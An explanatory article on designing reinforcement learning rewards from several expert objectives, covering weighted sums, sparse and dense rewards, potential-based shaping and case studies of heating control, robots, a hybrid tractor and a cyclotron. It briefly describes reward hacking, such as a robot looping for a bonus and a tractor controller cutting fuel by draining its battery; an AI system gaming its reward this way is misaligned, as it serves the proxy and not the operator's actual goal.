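# Combining expert objectives in reinforcement learning rewards: effects on learning speed and control quality

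## What is a reward made of several expert objectives?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring more reward. Engineers use the method to train controllers for robots, heating systems and data centres. Its working assumption is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this the reward hypothesis in their textbook on the field, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) quotes it.

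Practical tasks rarely come with a ready-made numerical reward, so an expert has to write a formula for it, usually by combining several objectives such as accuracy, energy use and safety. The operator, who may be the same person, then runs the system and is affected by the results. Roy (2024) writes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a poor formula can make the program learn inefficiently or learn behaviour nobody expected or wanted.

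### One heated room

Suppose, for example, that a controller sets a heat pump's power every fifteen minutes to keep a room at 21 °C. The *state* is the information available at that moment: the room temperature, the outdoor temperature, and the time of day. The *action* is the power setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts that rule.

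A cold room takes a while to warm up, so a controller that looked only at the next reward would do badly. Training therefore maximises the *return*, the discounted sum of all later rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead (about a day, in this room) counts for roughly 37% of an immediate one. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, presents the same formulation but warns that real buildings fit it only approximately, because sensors measure only part of the heat stored in walls and pipes.

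A plausible reward for the room is

$$r_{t+1} = -\left[\, w_T\,(T_{t+1}-21)^2 + w_E\,E_t + w_A\,(a_t-a_{t-1})^2 \,\right]$$

where T is the room temperature, E the energy used in the step and a the power setting. Each of the three terms is a *reward component*. The formula is a *weighted sum*: multiply each component by a fixed weight and add. All three are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero. Weighted sums are the usual form, and they turn up even when a language model writes the reward, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports.

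The shape of each term reflects expert knowledge. Squaring the temperature error penalises a four-degree miss sixteen times as heavily as a one-degree miss. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings, uses a squared error. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) instead applies no penalty between 20 and 26 °C and a proportional one outside that band. In winter, the band encourages the controller to let the room cool to 20 °C, which saves energy without a penalty, while the squared error keeps the room closer to its target.

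The energy term can measure energy use in kilowatt-hours or its cost. If it measures cost at a price that changes through the day, it also encodes the tariff, and training will tend to move heating into the cheap hours.

The last term protects the machinery by penalising frequent switching, which wears out a compressor. The expert has to supply that fact because it can't be learned from the temperature record or the electricity bill. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested penalties on abrupt actions and cut equipment switching by 60% in a two-zone building model. With such a penalty, the state has to include the previous action, because otherwise the same state and action could earn different rewards. Their version also penalises changes in the rate at which actions change, so they add the last three actions to the state.

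The weights act as exchange rates between objectives. With w_T = 1 and w_E = 2 per kilowatt-hour, an error of one degree for one step carries the same penalty as using half a kilowatt-hour. Experts seldom have a source for such a rate. *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) comes closer than most. It divides the price of a replacement compressor, about €2,000, by its rated 150,000 starts to get a penalty of €0.0133 per start. It also measures electricity in euros, but it measures discomfort in kelvin-hours (one degree outside the comfort band for one hour) and sets all the weights to 1. One kelvin-hour therefore counts as much as one euro, or about 75 well-spaced starts. This rate follows from setting the weights to 1 and isn't based on any information about the occupants.

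The scale of each term makes the weights even harder to interpret. The size of the energy term depends on the equipment and the building, so the same weights can represent different trade-offs in two houses. Taboga and colleagues divide each term by a constant based on the building type and the performance of a conventional controller, so that one weight can be used across the whole benchmark. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) weights power and temperature equally, at 0.5, but also multiplies the two terms by separate scaling factors of 1 and 0.005, so a reader can learn little about the actual trade-off from the 0.5 alone.

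When objectives conflict, changing their weights moves the result along the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. An expert can also enforce a requirement outside the reward, so that it needs no weight. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes an air-handling controller whose reward covers only temperature, while separate logic overrides any action that would push indoor CO₂ above 1,000 parts per million.

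### Sparse, dense and hybrid rewards

The room's reward is *dense*, meaning that it gives information at nearly every step. A *sparse* reward does so only rarely. For example, the expert could give 1 for each day the temperature stays within the comfort band all day and 0 for every other day. An untrained controller might then go for weeks without receiving a 1.

*Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines a reward as sparse if the fraction of possible state transitions whose reward exceeds the ordinary base level is above zero but far below one. The base level need not be zero. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program learning to bring a crystal to a target orientation received −1 at every step and +100 on arrival. This reward was still sparse because the −1 was the same whichever way the crystal turned.

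A *hybrid* reward mixes signals of different kinds. For example, the hand-written robot rewards used for comparison in *RDA* (2026) typically add a success bonus to hints based on distance from the goal. The signals can also be used in sequence. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a paper on simplifying quantum circuits, describes training first on distance to the solution and then only on success, which worked better than training only on distance.

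Experts often add components to a reward because the agent reaches the real goal too rarely to learn from it. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for a video-generating model rewarded only for success. A thousand training steps raised its success rate on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the rate went from 2.4% to 2.5%, because the model succeeded too rarely for the reward to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

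Giving reward more often does not necessarily help, though. Molinghen and Lenaerts deleted unrewarded moves from a small maze-like task, which raised the density of reward, but random exploration then reached the exit less often. In a second experiment, they kept the density fixed and delayed the reward for finishing a subtask by zero to four steps. Shorter delays gave better policies. The placement of rewards matters at least as much as their number, and one common way to place them is with a potential function, an expert's score for how promising each state is.

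Other goals have several parts from the outset. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues listed multi-objective or poorly specified rewards among nine obstacles to practical use in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They noted that a robot's operators may want good performance on the task along with speed, energy efficiency and low wear.

Some goals are hard to measure. Comfort depends on humidity and air movement as well as temperature, but *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* used temperature as a proxy for comfort because its testbed had no sensors for the other two. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) instead bases the discomfort term on occupants' feedback. Any proxy leaves a gap between the reward and the operator's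 objective, and a policy that scores highly by exploiting that gap is reward hacking.

### The training reward and the designer's own measure

The reward used in training need not be the measure used to judge the result. In the heat-pump study, Ahmed and colleagues trained two controllers on the same reward, one with soft actor-critic (SAC) and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both standard algorithms. They then measured discomfort, cost and compressor starts separately on a more detailed simulator. Over two weeks of peak heating, the SAC controller cut discomfort from the conventional controller's 8.38 kelvin-hours to 0.78, at 11.5% higher cost, and never restarted the compressor. The PPO controller was cheaper than the conventional one only because it left the room cold, and it started the compressor 4.29 times a day, compared with 1.07 for the conventional one. A single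 total would have hidden the under-heating. The SAC controller's count of zero restarts calls for some caution because the study counted any output above 0.1% of capacity as "on", whereas a real variable-speed unit cannot run steadily below 10 to 20%.

Once the two formulas are separate, an expert can treat the training reward as something to choose. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the choice as an optimisation problem. Fix a learning program A, a set of candidate rewards R, and a range of environments 𝓔 in which A should do well. Let F be the designer's own measure (they call it fitness), which assigns a score to the whole history h of the program learning and acting. The optimal reward is then

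$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\,F(h)\,\big], \qquad h = \text{history of } A \text{ learning in } E \text{ under } r$$

The reward design problem is to choose the reward, r*, whose trained policy scores best on the designer's own measure, F. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the later name, the optimal reward problem. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

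The 2009 experiments showed how much the best reward can differ from fitness. A simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not increase fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry alone (−0.01), and every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. Performance depended heavily on the size of that penalty and peaked when the difference between the two values was 0.04. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal drank when it should have been eating.

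Rewarding only the desired outcome can be second best when a program has limited experience. With unlimited experience, the program in that experiment would have converged on the best policy for whatever reward it had. Because its experience was limited, the thirst penalty helped by giving it information early on that it would otherwise have had to discover by accident.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, extended the point to other limits. Their simulated bird hunted for worms in three dead-end corridors and could detect a worm only on its own square. Rewarded only for eating, it averaged 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than by moving at random (0.0060). A reward with a small weight on eating and a large weight on actions it had not tried recently raised the average to 0.0745. A more capable program, which remembered where it had looked, reached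 0.1153.

In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. The extra component helped at intermediate planning depths but stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach food from anywhere on the grid. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an unbounded program gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's measure. Real controllers have limited training, sensors and computing power, so there is still a case for giving them a separate training reward.

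These environments are small, and searching exhaustively over rewards is impractical for most real equipment. The principle still has support, however. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that common tests of rewards, including those for language models, wrongly treat every departure from the true reward as harmful.

### Learning speed and final quality

Comparing two rewards requires measuring both learning speed and final quality. *Learning speed* is measured by the training experience needed to reach a stated level of performance; less is better. *Final quality* is how well the trained policy performs on the measures the operator cares about. A reward can change one without changing the other. In the crystal experiment, *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* reports that the sparse reward slowed training compared with a dense one, but both reached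 the same performance by the end. An expert who stopped both runs halfway would have wrongly concluded that the dense reward gives a better controller. A lifetime total, like the one in the 2009 grid world, combines the two, since it rises if the program learns sooner or ends up better.

To measure learning speed, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues add up how far each training episode's return falls short of the best final return until performance settles, then divide the total by that best return. The result is the lost performance, measured in episodes. This measure works for comparing algorithms trained on the same reward but not for comparing different rewards, because a return has meaning only under the reward that produced it.

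Multiplying the room's reward by ten makes every return ten times larger but leaves the best policy unchanged. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises every return by 100 if γ = 0.99 and the task never ends, but it does not change the room's temperature. Adding a penalty on abrupt actions either lowers the return of an unchanged policy or leaves it the same.

In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the strongest smoothness penalty makes a simulated running robot's movements much less jerky but lowers its average "reward" from 1,052 to 725. The paper does not specify whether the 725 includes the penalty. If it does, part of the drop is the penalty itself, and the robot may run nearly as well as before. Otherwise, its performance fell by almost a third.

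Dividing each return by a reference return does not solve this problem, because changing the energy weight changes both returns. Taboga and colleagues report such a ratio, using a conventional controller in the same building as the reference, which makes scores easier to read. For the heated room, a fair comparison runs both finished policies through the same weather and measures degree-hours of error, kilowatt-hours and compressor starts for each. Learning speed should likewise be measured against a target such as "within one degree for 95% of the day" instead of a level of return.

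## Which expert hints speed up learning without changing the task?

Reward shaping means adding hints to a reward to make learning easier. The expert wants the program to learn sooner and still finish with the policy that is best under the original reward. A careless hint, even a very small bonus, can teach it a different policy.

### A bonus worth collecting forever

Suppose a robot stands at a checkpoint, and a goal worth 10 lies nine steps further on. No other step earns anything, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Random movement seldom takes the robot as far as the goal, so the expert adds a bonus of 1 for each return to the checkpoint, hoping to keep the robot near the right route. The robot can step away and step back, which earns the bonus every second step. Starting from the checkpoint, the two policies are worth

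$$\text{goal: } 0.9^8\times 10 = 4.30 \qquad\qquad \text{loop: } 0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.81}=4.74$$

The exponent for the goal is 8 because a reward on the next step is not discounted. Under the new reward, the best policy is to loop and never reach the goal. Even one lap before heading to the goal raises the return from 4.30 to 4.39.

A bonus of 0.9 would have been harmless here, since looping would be worth only 4.26. But if the goal were one step further away, going there would be worth 3.87, and even a bonus of 0.9 would be too large. To choose a safe bonus, the expert has to know how long the route is, which is much of what the robot was supposed to learn.

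### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this problem whatever the length of the route. The expert scores each state with a potential function Φ. For a move from state s to state s′, the program receives the original reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty. By the theorem, for any potential function, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the original one.

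The proof takes a few lines. Let the program pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The hints it collects, discounted like any other reward, add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots$$

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so the sum collapses like a telescope. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential has an upper and a lower limit, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, because γ is less than 1. The shaped return G′ is therefore

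$$G'_0 = G_0 - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy starts from the same state, so each loses the same amount of return. A policy that was ahead by 3 is still ahead by 3, and the full ranking stays the same, even among mediocre policies.

The expert can replace the checkpoint bonus with a potential of 1 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. Leaving the checkpoint then gives a reward of −1, and returning gives 0.9. After discounting, a looping robot collects −1 + 0.81 − 0.81 + 0.66 − 0.66 and so on, which adds up to exactly −1. A robot that goes to the goal also gets −1 on its first step, but it then collects the goal reward, for a total of 3.30. Going to the goal therefore earns 4.30 more than looping, the same difference as before the expert added any hint.

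The cancellation can fail when an attempt ends early. If an attempt stops at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total reward, and its size depends on the state the policy has reached. Suppose the checkpoint has a potential of 20 and every attempt stops after ten steps. A looping robot then ends on the checkpoint with 20 × 0.9¹⁰ = 6.97 left over, more than the 4.30 for reaching the goal. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes the state in which a time limit cuts off a training attempt, a case that is easy to overlook. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general method that cancels the leftover term by adding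 one extra move at the end, to an artificial state with zero potential.

The potential form is also necessary when the expert knows nothing about how the task works. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the formal description of a task's states, actions, rewards, and chances of moving from one state to another). Without such assumptions, the only other safe change is to multiply the whole reward by a positive number. An expert who knows more about the task can sometimes use other bonuses. For example, the bonus of 0.9 was not a potential, but it did no damage with the goal nine steps away.

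How much more freely an expert can change the reward depends on what the expert knows. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) considers a teacher who already has an optimal policy for one task. The teacher may use any reward function under which each departure from that policy loses at least as much reward as it did under the original function. That policy then stays optimal, and no policy that was worse under the original function can become optimal. This condition suits a teacher training a learner on a solved task, but it helps less with a new machine that nobody yet knows how to run well.

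### The same hint as a starting estimate

A potential can also enter the program without touching the reward. Many learning programs store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. One of the simplest, Q-learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and the estimate from the latest step, and α sets how much of that gap to close. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a program with shaped rewards makes the same corrections throughout learning as an unshaped program whose initial estimates have the potential added to them.

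The reason is visible in the formula. Let one program receive the hints and hold estimates Q′. Let the other receive no hints and start with Q = Q′ + Φ. The gap for the shaped program is

$$r+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')-Q'(s,a)$$

Grouping each potential with the estimate for the same state turns this into r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), the gap for the unshaped program. Both programs therefore make equal corrections, and their estimates always differ by Φ. The potential shifts every action's estimate in a state by the same amount, so it does not affect which action looks best or by how much. If both programs choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, they behave identically.

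For the robot, a potential of 1 at the checkpoint is equivalent to an initial guess that every action there is worth 1 instead of 0. Experience gradually replaces the guess, so the potential can direct early exploration without changing the final policy. This suggests that shaping is most useful with neural networks, because adding a hint to the reward is easier than setting a network's initial outputs. With a table, an expert can enter the initial estimates directly. The equivalence holds only for a fixed potential. If the potential changes during training, the optimal policy stays the same, but Müller and Kudenko note that learning no longer matches any simple choice of initial estimates.

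### Shaping one objective among several

For the heated room, an expert might have a hint for only one of the three reward components, for example that a room closer to 21 °C is more promising. Mannion and colleagues extended the theorem to this case. Give each objective c its own potential Φ_c, which may be zero. The telescoping sum then works for each objective separately, and the value V_c of a policy on that objective becomes

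$$V'_c(s_0) = V_c(s_0) - \Phi_c(s_0)$$

Each objective shifts by an amount that does not depend on the policy. If one policy was better than another on energy and worse on temperature, it still is, so the Pareto front contains the same policies as before. The result also holds when the expert combines the components in a weighted sum and then shapes the total. Mannion and colleagues expected separate potentials to work better for weakly correlated objectives and a single potential for strongly correlated ones, but they left the question open.

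In 2017, Mannion and colleagues tested the theorem on a small game in which a submarine searches for treasure. The two objectives are to find a valuable treasure and to keep the trip short, but the richer treasures lie further away. The game has ten treasures and ten policies on the Pareto front. They trained Q-learning with 100 different weightings of the objectives, using no potential, a good one that led along the best routes, or a poor one that led to the top right corner, far from any treasure. In a version of the game that suits weighted sums, the good potential sped up learning and the poor one slowed it down, but Q-learning eventually found all ten policies in all three set-ups.

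In the original version, all three found only two of the ten policies, because weighted sums cannot reach the other eight. The good potential made the program try more of those eight during training, but the program had dropped them by the end. Shaping can lead a program to try a good policy, but it does not make the program keep that policy when another earns a higher reward.

### How much experience can a hint save?

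Policy invariance guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the speed of learning still depends on the potential Φ. The fastest potential in principle is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the best return obtainable from each state. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, show that when Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for every other action. The program can then judge each move without waiting to see where it leads.

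At the checkpoint, V\* is 4.30. One step closer to the goal it is 4.78, so moving forward earns 0.9 × 4.78 − 4.30, which is zero. One step in the wrong direction it is 3.87, so moving there earns −0.82 immediately, and the agent no longer has to wait nine steps for feedback. But an expert who knew V\* would not need to train anything. Zou and colleagues therefore learn an approximation from similar tasks, and an engineer usually has to guess.

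Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much a rough guess can save. Their analysis makes these assumptions:

- The task has a finite set of states S and actions A, and each attempt lasts H steps.
- The program knows the reward function, and each reward lies between 0 and 1.
- No state can occur at two different times within an attempt.
- The expert supplies a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of each state, and for some number β ≥ 1 the true value never exceeds βṼ(s).

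A guess with β = 1.5, for instance, may fall short of the true value by up to a third. The program starts from a standard method that gives rarely tried actions an exploration bonus. It uses the guess to modify this method in two ways, rather than adding the guess to the reward. First, it scales the bonus for each action by the guessed value of the states that follow, so it explores unpromising regions less. Second, it caps its own estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s), which prevents high estimates where the expert's guess rules out large rewards.

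The cap lets the program discard parts of the task. If the highest value that the guess allows for an action is lower than the state's true optimal value by at least a margin Δ, the program soon stops choosing that action. B_Δ is the set of such state–action pairs that the program can still reach, and P_Δ is the set of states that can be reached only through them. Once the program has tried the pairs in B_Δ often enough, it never visits the states in P_Δ again.

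Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total amount by which the policies used in T attempts fall short of the best policy. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the regret is of the order

$$\min_{\Delta}\Big[\,H\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S\setminus P_\Delta|\,|A|\,T\,L}\;+\;\beta^2\tilde V_{\max}^2\sqrt{H\,|B_\Delta|}\;L\,C_\Delta\Big]$$

where Ṽ_max is the largest guess, L is the logarithm of Ṽ_max|S||A|T/δ, and C_Δ is the smaller of √(|S||A|)/Δ and βṼ_max√(H|B_Δ|)/Δ². The term that grows with √T counts only the states outside P_Δ. The discarded states affect only the other term, which grows with the logarithm of T and matters less and less in a long run.

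Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a maze and the guess rules out the left half. Halving the number of states reduces the √T term by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The scaled bonus can reduce the bound much more, because it replaces the H² in the corresponding bound without a guess with HβṼ_max. In a task that gives a reward of 1 once within 100 steps, no state is worth more than 1, so one factor of H can fall from 100 to about β.

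The bound is an upper limit for one particular program in small tasks, so it doesn't predict how long a robot with a neural network will take to learn. Simulations showed the same pattern, however. Gupta and colleagues tested an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor with the start in the middle and the goal at one end. They made imperfect guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors. Using the guess both ways generally worked best, followed by the cap alone. The guess saved the most experience in the double corridor, where it could rule out the whole wrong half, and much less in the single corridor, which had no wrong half. An expert hint is therefore most useful when it rules out large parts of the task that the program would otherwise explore.

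A hint also has to suit the learner's current policy. Devidze and colleagues measure this by how much that policy would improve after one update with a given reward. In their simplest version, a reward scores well if it favours the better actions in states that both the learner and the target policy visit often. The most useful reward changes as the learner improves, so their teacher chooses a new one during training.

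### Adding a constant to the potential

Even the ideal potential can fail if the program starts with unsuitable estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave Q-learning the optimal value function as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The program converged quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they were −1 or +1.

When all estimates start at the same value Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if

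$$r + F(s,s') > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

This test should pass good moves and fail bad ones, but a reward of −1 at every step can make every move fail, and a reward of +1 can make every move pass. In either case, the program can't learn from its first visits which move was better.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every non-final state. This does not change which of those states look more promising, but it changes each hint by (γ − 1)c, because the discount γ applies only to the next state's potential. To shift every reward by b, the expert sets c = b/(γ − 1). The best choice of b is (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step. With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 0 and a reward of −1 per step, b is 1 and c is −20.

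In the 2025 experiments, a robot crossed a grid, and the reward included a potential based on its distance from the goal. When only the goal earned a reward, Müller and Kudenko tried three sets of initial estimates. For each set, only adding the matching constant to the potential led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, again only the matching constant worked, but not in every run. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so a constant of −20 adds 20 to the reward for entering any final state, including wherever the robot is when time runs out. Some runs converged very quickly, while in others the robot kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

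The method also worked with a neural network on two standard control problems, though less precisely. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and receives −1 per step. The predicted shift of 1 gave the best policies, and only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and receives +1 per step, any shift of zero or below learned faster than no shaping, while positive shifts kept performance close to zero.

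The controller in the heated room can also receive positive hints without making progress. Suppose the potential is minus the size of the temperature error, with γ = 0.99. If the room stays 2 °C too cold or 2 °C too warm, the controller receives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = +0.02 at every step. If the error grows slightly, from 2.00 to 2.01, the hint is still positive. Müller and Kudenko show that every continuous potential gives the wrong sign for some small changes. The theorem still holds, because the sum over the whole run cancels as before. But after only a few steps, a program has received individual hints, not the full sum, and a controller that changes the temperature by hundredths of a degree per step could get many misleading ones.

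### A walking robot, a tractor and a cyclotron

Engineers use the term "reward shaping" for much more than potential-based rewards. Gupta and colleagues remark that practical applications rarely use hints that preserve the optimal policy, and that most use hand-made rewards that may bias it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how far this practice departs from the theorem.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, come closest to it. Their reward for simulated robots adds two things to the original:

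$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) - \lambda\,a^{\top}Qa$$

The potential Φ combines task progress with the negative of the robot's mechanical energy, so low-energy states score higher. A weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential, so the theorem covers it. The last term penalises large actions such as high joint torques, with a matrix Q that weights the different motors and a coefficient λ. This term is not a potential, and Liao and colleagues say that it shifts the optimal policy towards lower energy use. They need it because a potential depends only on states. A motor that pushes hard left and then hard right can leave the robot almost where it was, with little change in the potential despite the effort.

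They tested the combination on four tasks with four learning algorithms, repeating each run with five random seeds. The results with SAC were the most consistent:

| Simulated task | Episodes to reach a set score, plain → shaped | Final return, plain → shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker (Ant) | 1,240 → 890 | 3,157 → 4,183 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,050 → 830 | 2,520 → 3,354 |
| Lunar lander | 620 → 290 | 268 → 289 |
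| Humanoid | 2,080 → 2,120 | 4,988 → 5,228 |

With the hint, the lander learned in less than half the episodes, but the humanoid learned no faster. Part of the gain may come from tuning, because Liao and colleagues searched for good values of the hint's coefficients but left the learning algorithms at their default settings, both with and without hints.

They also removed the parts of the reward one at a time. Dropping the action penalty lowered the Ant's score by 17.2%. Dropping the task potential lowered it by 22.2%, although in theory a potential has no effect on the best policy. The theory can still hold, because these programs stop training well before they reach the best policy, so a hint that only affects learning speed also affects final quality.

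The method failed for the Ant with another algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), where the score fell from 610 to 456 and varied far more. DDPG explores by adding large random disturbances to its actions, and the action penalty lowers the reward for those disturbances. Liao and colleagues report that setting λ to zero restored the original performance. An expert therefore can't judge a penalty on actions without knowing how the algorithm explores.

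The tractor study departs much further from the theorem. Abououf, Bhatti and Ahmed (2025), in *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control*, trained a controller for a simulated hybrid tractor, which divides work between a diesel engine and a battery. The original reward was minus the fuel burned. The controller converged after about 9,000 episodes and used only 0.30 gallons, but it did so by running down the battery and operating the engine at a poor 20–25% efficiency.

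Abououf and colleagues then wrote a new reward based on engine efficiency. The reward is 2.46 per step when the engine is off, 1 plus the efficiency when the engine runs in its best range of 110 to 190 kW, and negative at other power levels. They describe this as reward shaping, but it replaces the fuel reward instead of adding a potential to it, so the theorem does not guarantee the same policy. The policy did change, and the new controller ran the engine at 43% efficiency and used 1.75 gallons.

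The two fuel figures are not comparable, because the battery ended at 70% charge in one case and 83.6% in the other. A fairer comparison is with the optimum that Abououf and colleagues computed with full knowledge of the work cycle. It used 1.70 gallons and also left the battery at 83.6%. The new controller's fuel use was within 3% of that optimum and, according to the paper's tables, 10.2% below the 1.95 gallons used by a conventional tractor. (The text gives 12.8%, which is the saving for the computed optimum.) The expert's reward gave a more useful controller because the original reward had left out the state of the battery, so the change was a correction of the task rather than a hint about how to do it.

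The correction did not speed up learning. Training took about 37,000 episodes, four times as many as before, although the two counts measure convergence on different rewards. A hint outside the reward did save time. Abououf and colleagues filled about a quarter of the program's memory of past experience with examples from the computed optimum, and training reached the same final result in 25,000 episodes. With a mixture of optimal examples and examples from a simple rule, it took 32,000. Like Wiewiora's initial estimates, such examples change where learning starts without changing the reward.

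The cyclotron study tested a reward on a real machine. A cyclotron accelerates protons along a widening spiral, and operators must keep the beam in step with the accelerating voltage. Over 11 days in April and May 2025, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025), in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*, let a program control 14 settings of a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Its reward combined beam quality, a penalty for heavy use of the 12 small correction coils, and a large penalty for triggering a safety stop. The beam-quality part was

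$$R_{\text{beam}} = -\tfrac12\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{E_{\text{phase}}}{10}\right)+\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta I_{\text{loss}}}{30}\right)\right]$$

where ΔI_loss measures lost beam and E_phase is a weighted timing error across eight probes. The weights rise from 1 for the inner probes to 5 for the outermost, because errors near the exit do the most damage. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a single terrible reading cannot swamp everything else.

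The program learned to tune the machine in each of five configurations, which differ in how many turns the beam makes before it exits:

| Turns | Starting point | Steps to converge | Hours | Safety stops in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | From scratch | 535 | 4.0 | 21 |
| 73 | Pretrained on a model of past data | 291 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 74 | Policy learned at 73 turns | 1,117 | 5.8 | 51 |
| 89 | From scratch | 114 | 0.9 | 0 |
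| 60 | From scratch | 217 | 2.1 | 4 |

(The paper's summary table lists the 89-turn run as pretrained, but the text describes it as the run from scratch.) Human operators usually changed configuration faster, in 9 to 47 minutes. The trained policies' advantage was that they then corrected drifts overnight without triggering a safety stop.

Haj Tahar and colleagues found that reward design and machine-specific constraints affected the speed, stability and safety of learning much more than moderate changes to the algorithm's settings. In limited tests, changing the learning rate, batch size and amount of exploration brought no significant improvement over the defaults. The finding is plausible, but it is hard to credit to the reward alone because it also covers limits on the allowed actions and a technique that cut the magnet's settling time from about 60 seconds to 10. The paper gives no figures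 that separate these effects.

The theorem does not apply to the cyclotron's reward either, because there was no earlier reward to preserve. Timing errors, beam losses and safety stops define the task. Only the penalty on the correction coils resembles a hint, since it steers the program toward adjusting the main magnet first. This penalty is not potential-based, so if perfect timing required heavy use of the correction coils, the program would learn to use them less and get slightly worse timing.

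### What a wrong hint costs

A wrong hint given as a potential slows learning. The poor potential in the treasure game pointed away from every treasure, but the program still found all the policies it would have found without it. Wrong hints that change only the starting point can also slow learning. On the cyclotron, pretraining helped at 73 turns, where the old data resembled the new conditions. At 89 turns, with half the accelerating cavities switched off, pretraining made learning slower and less stable than starting from scratch.

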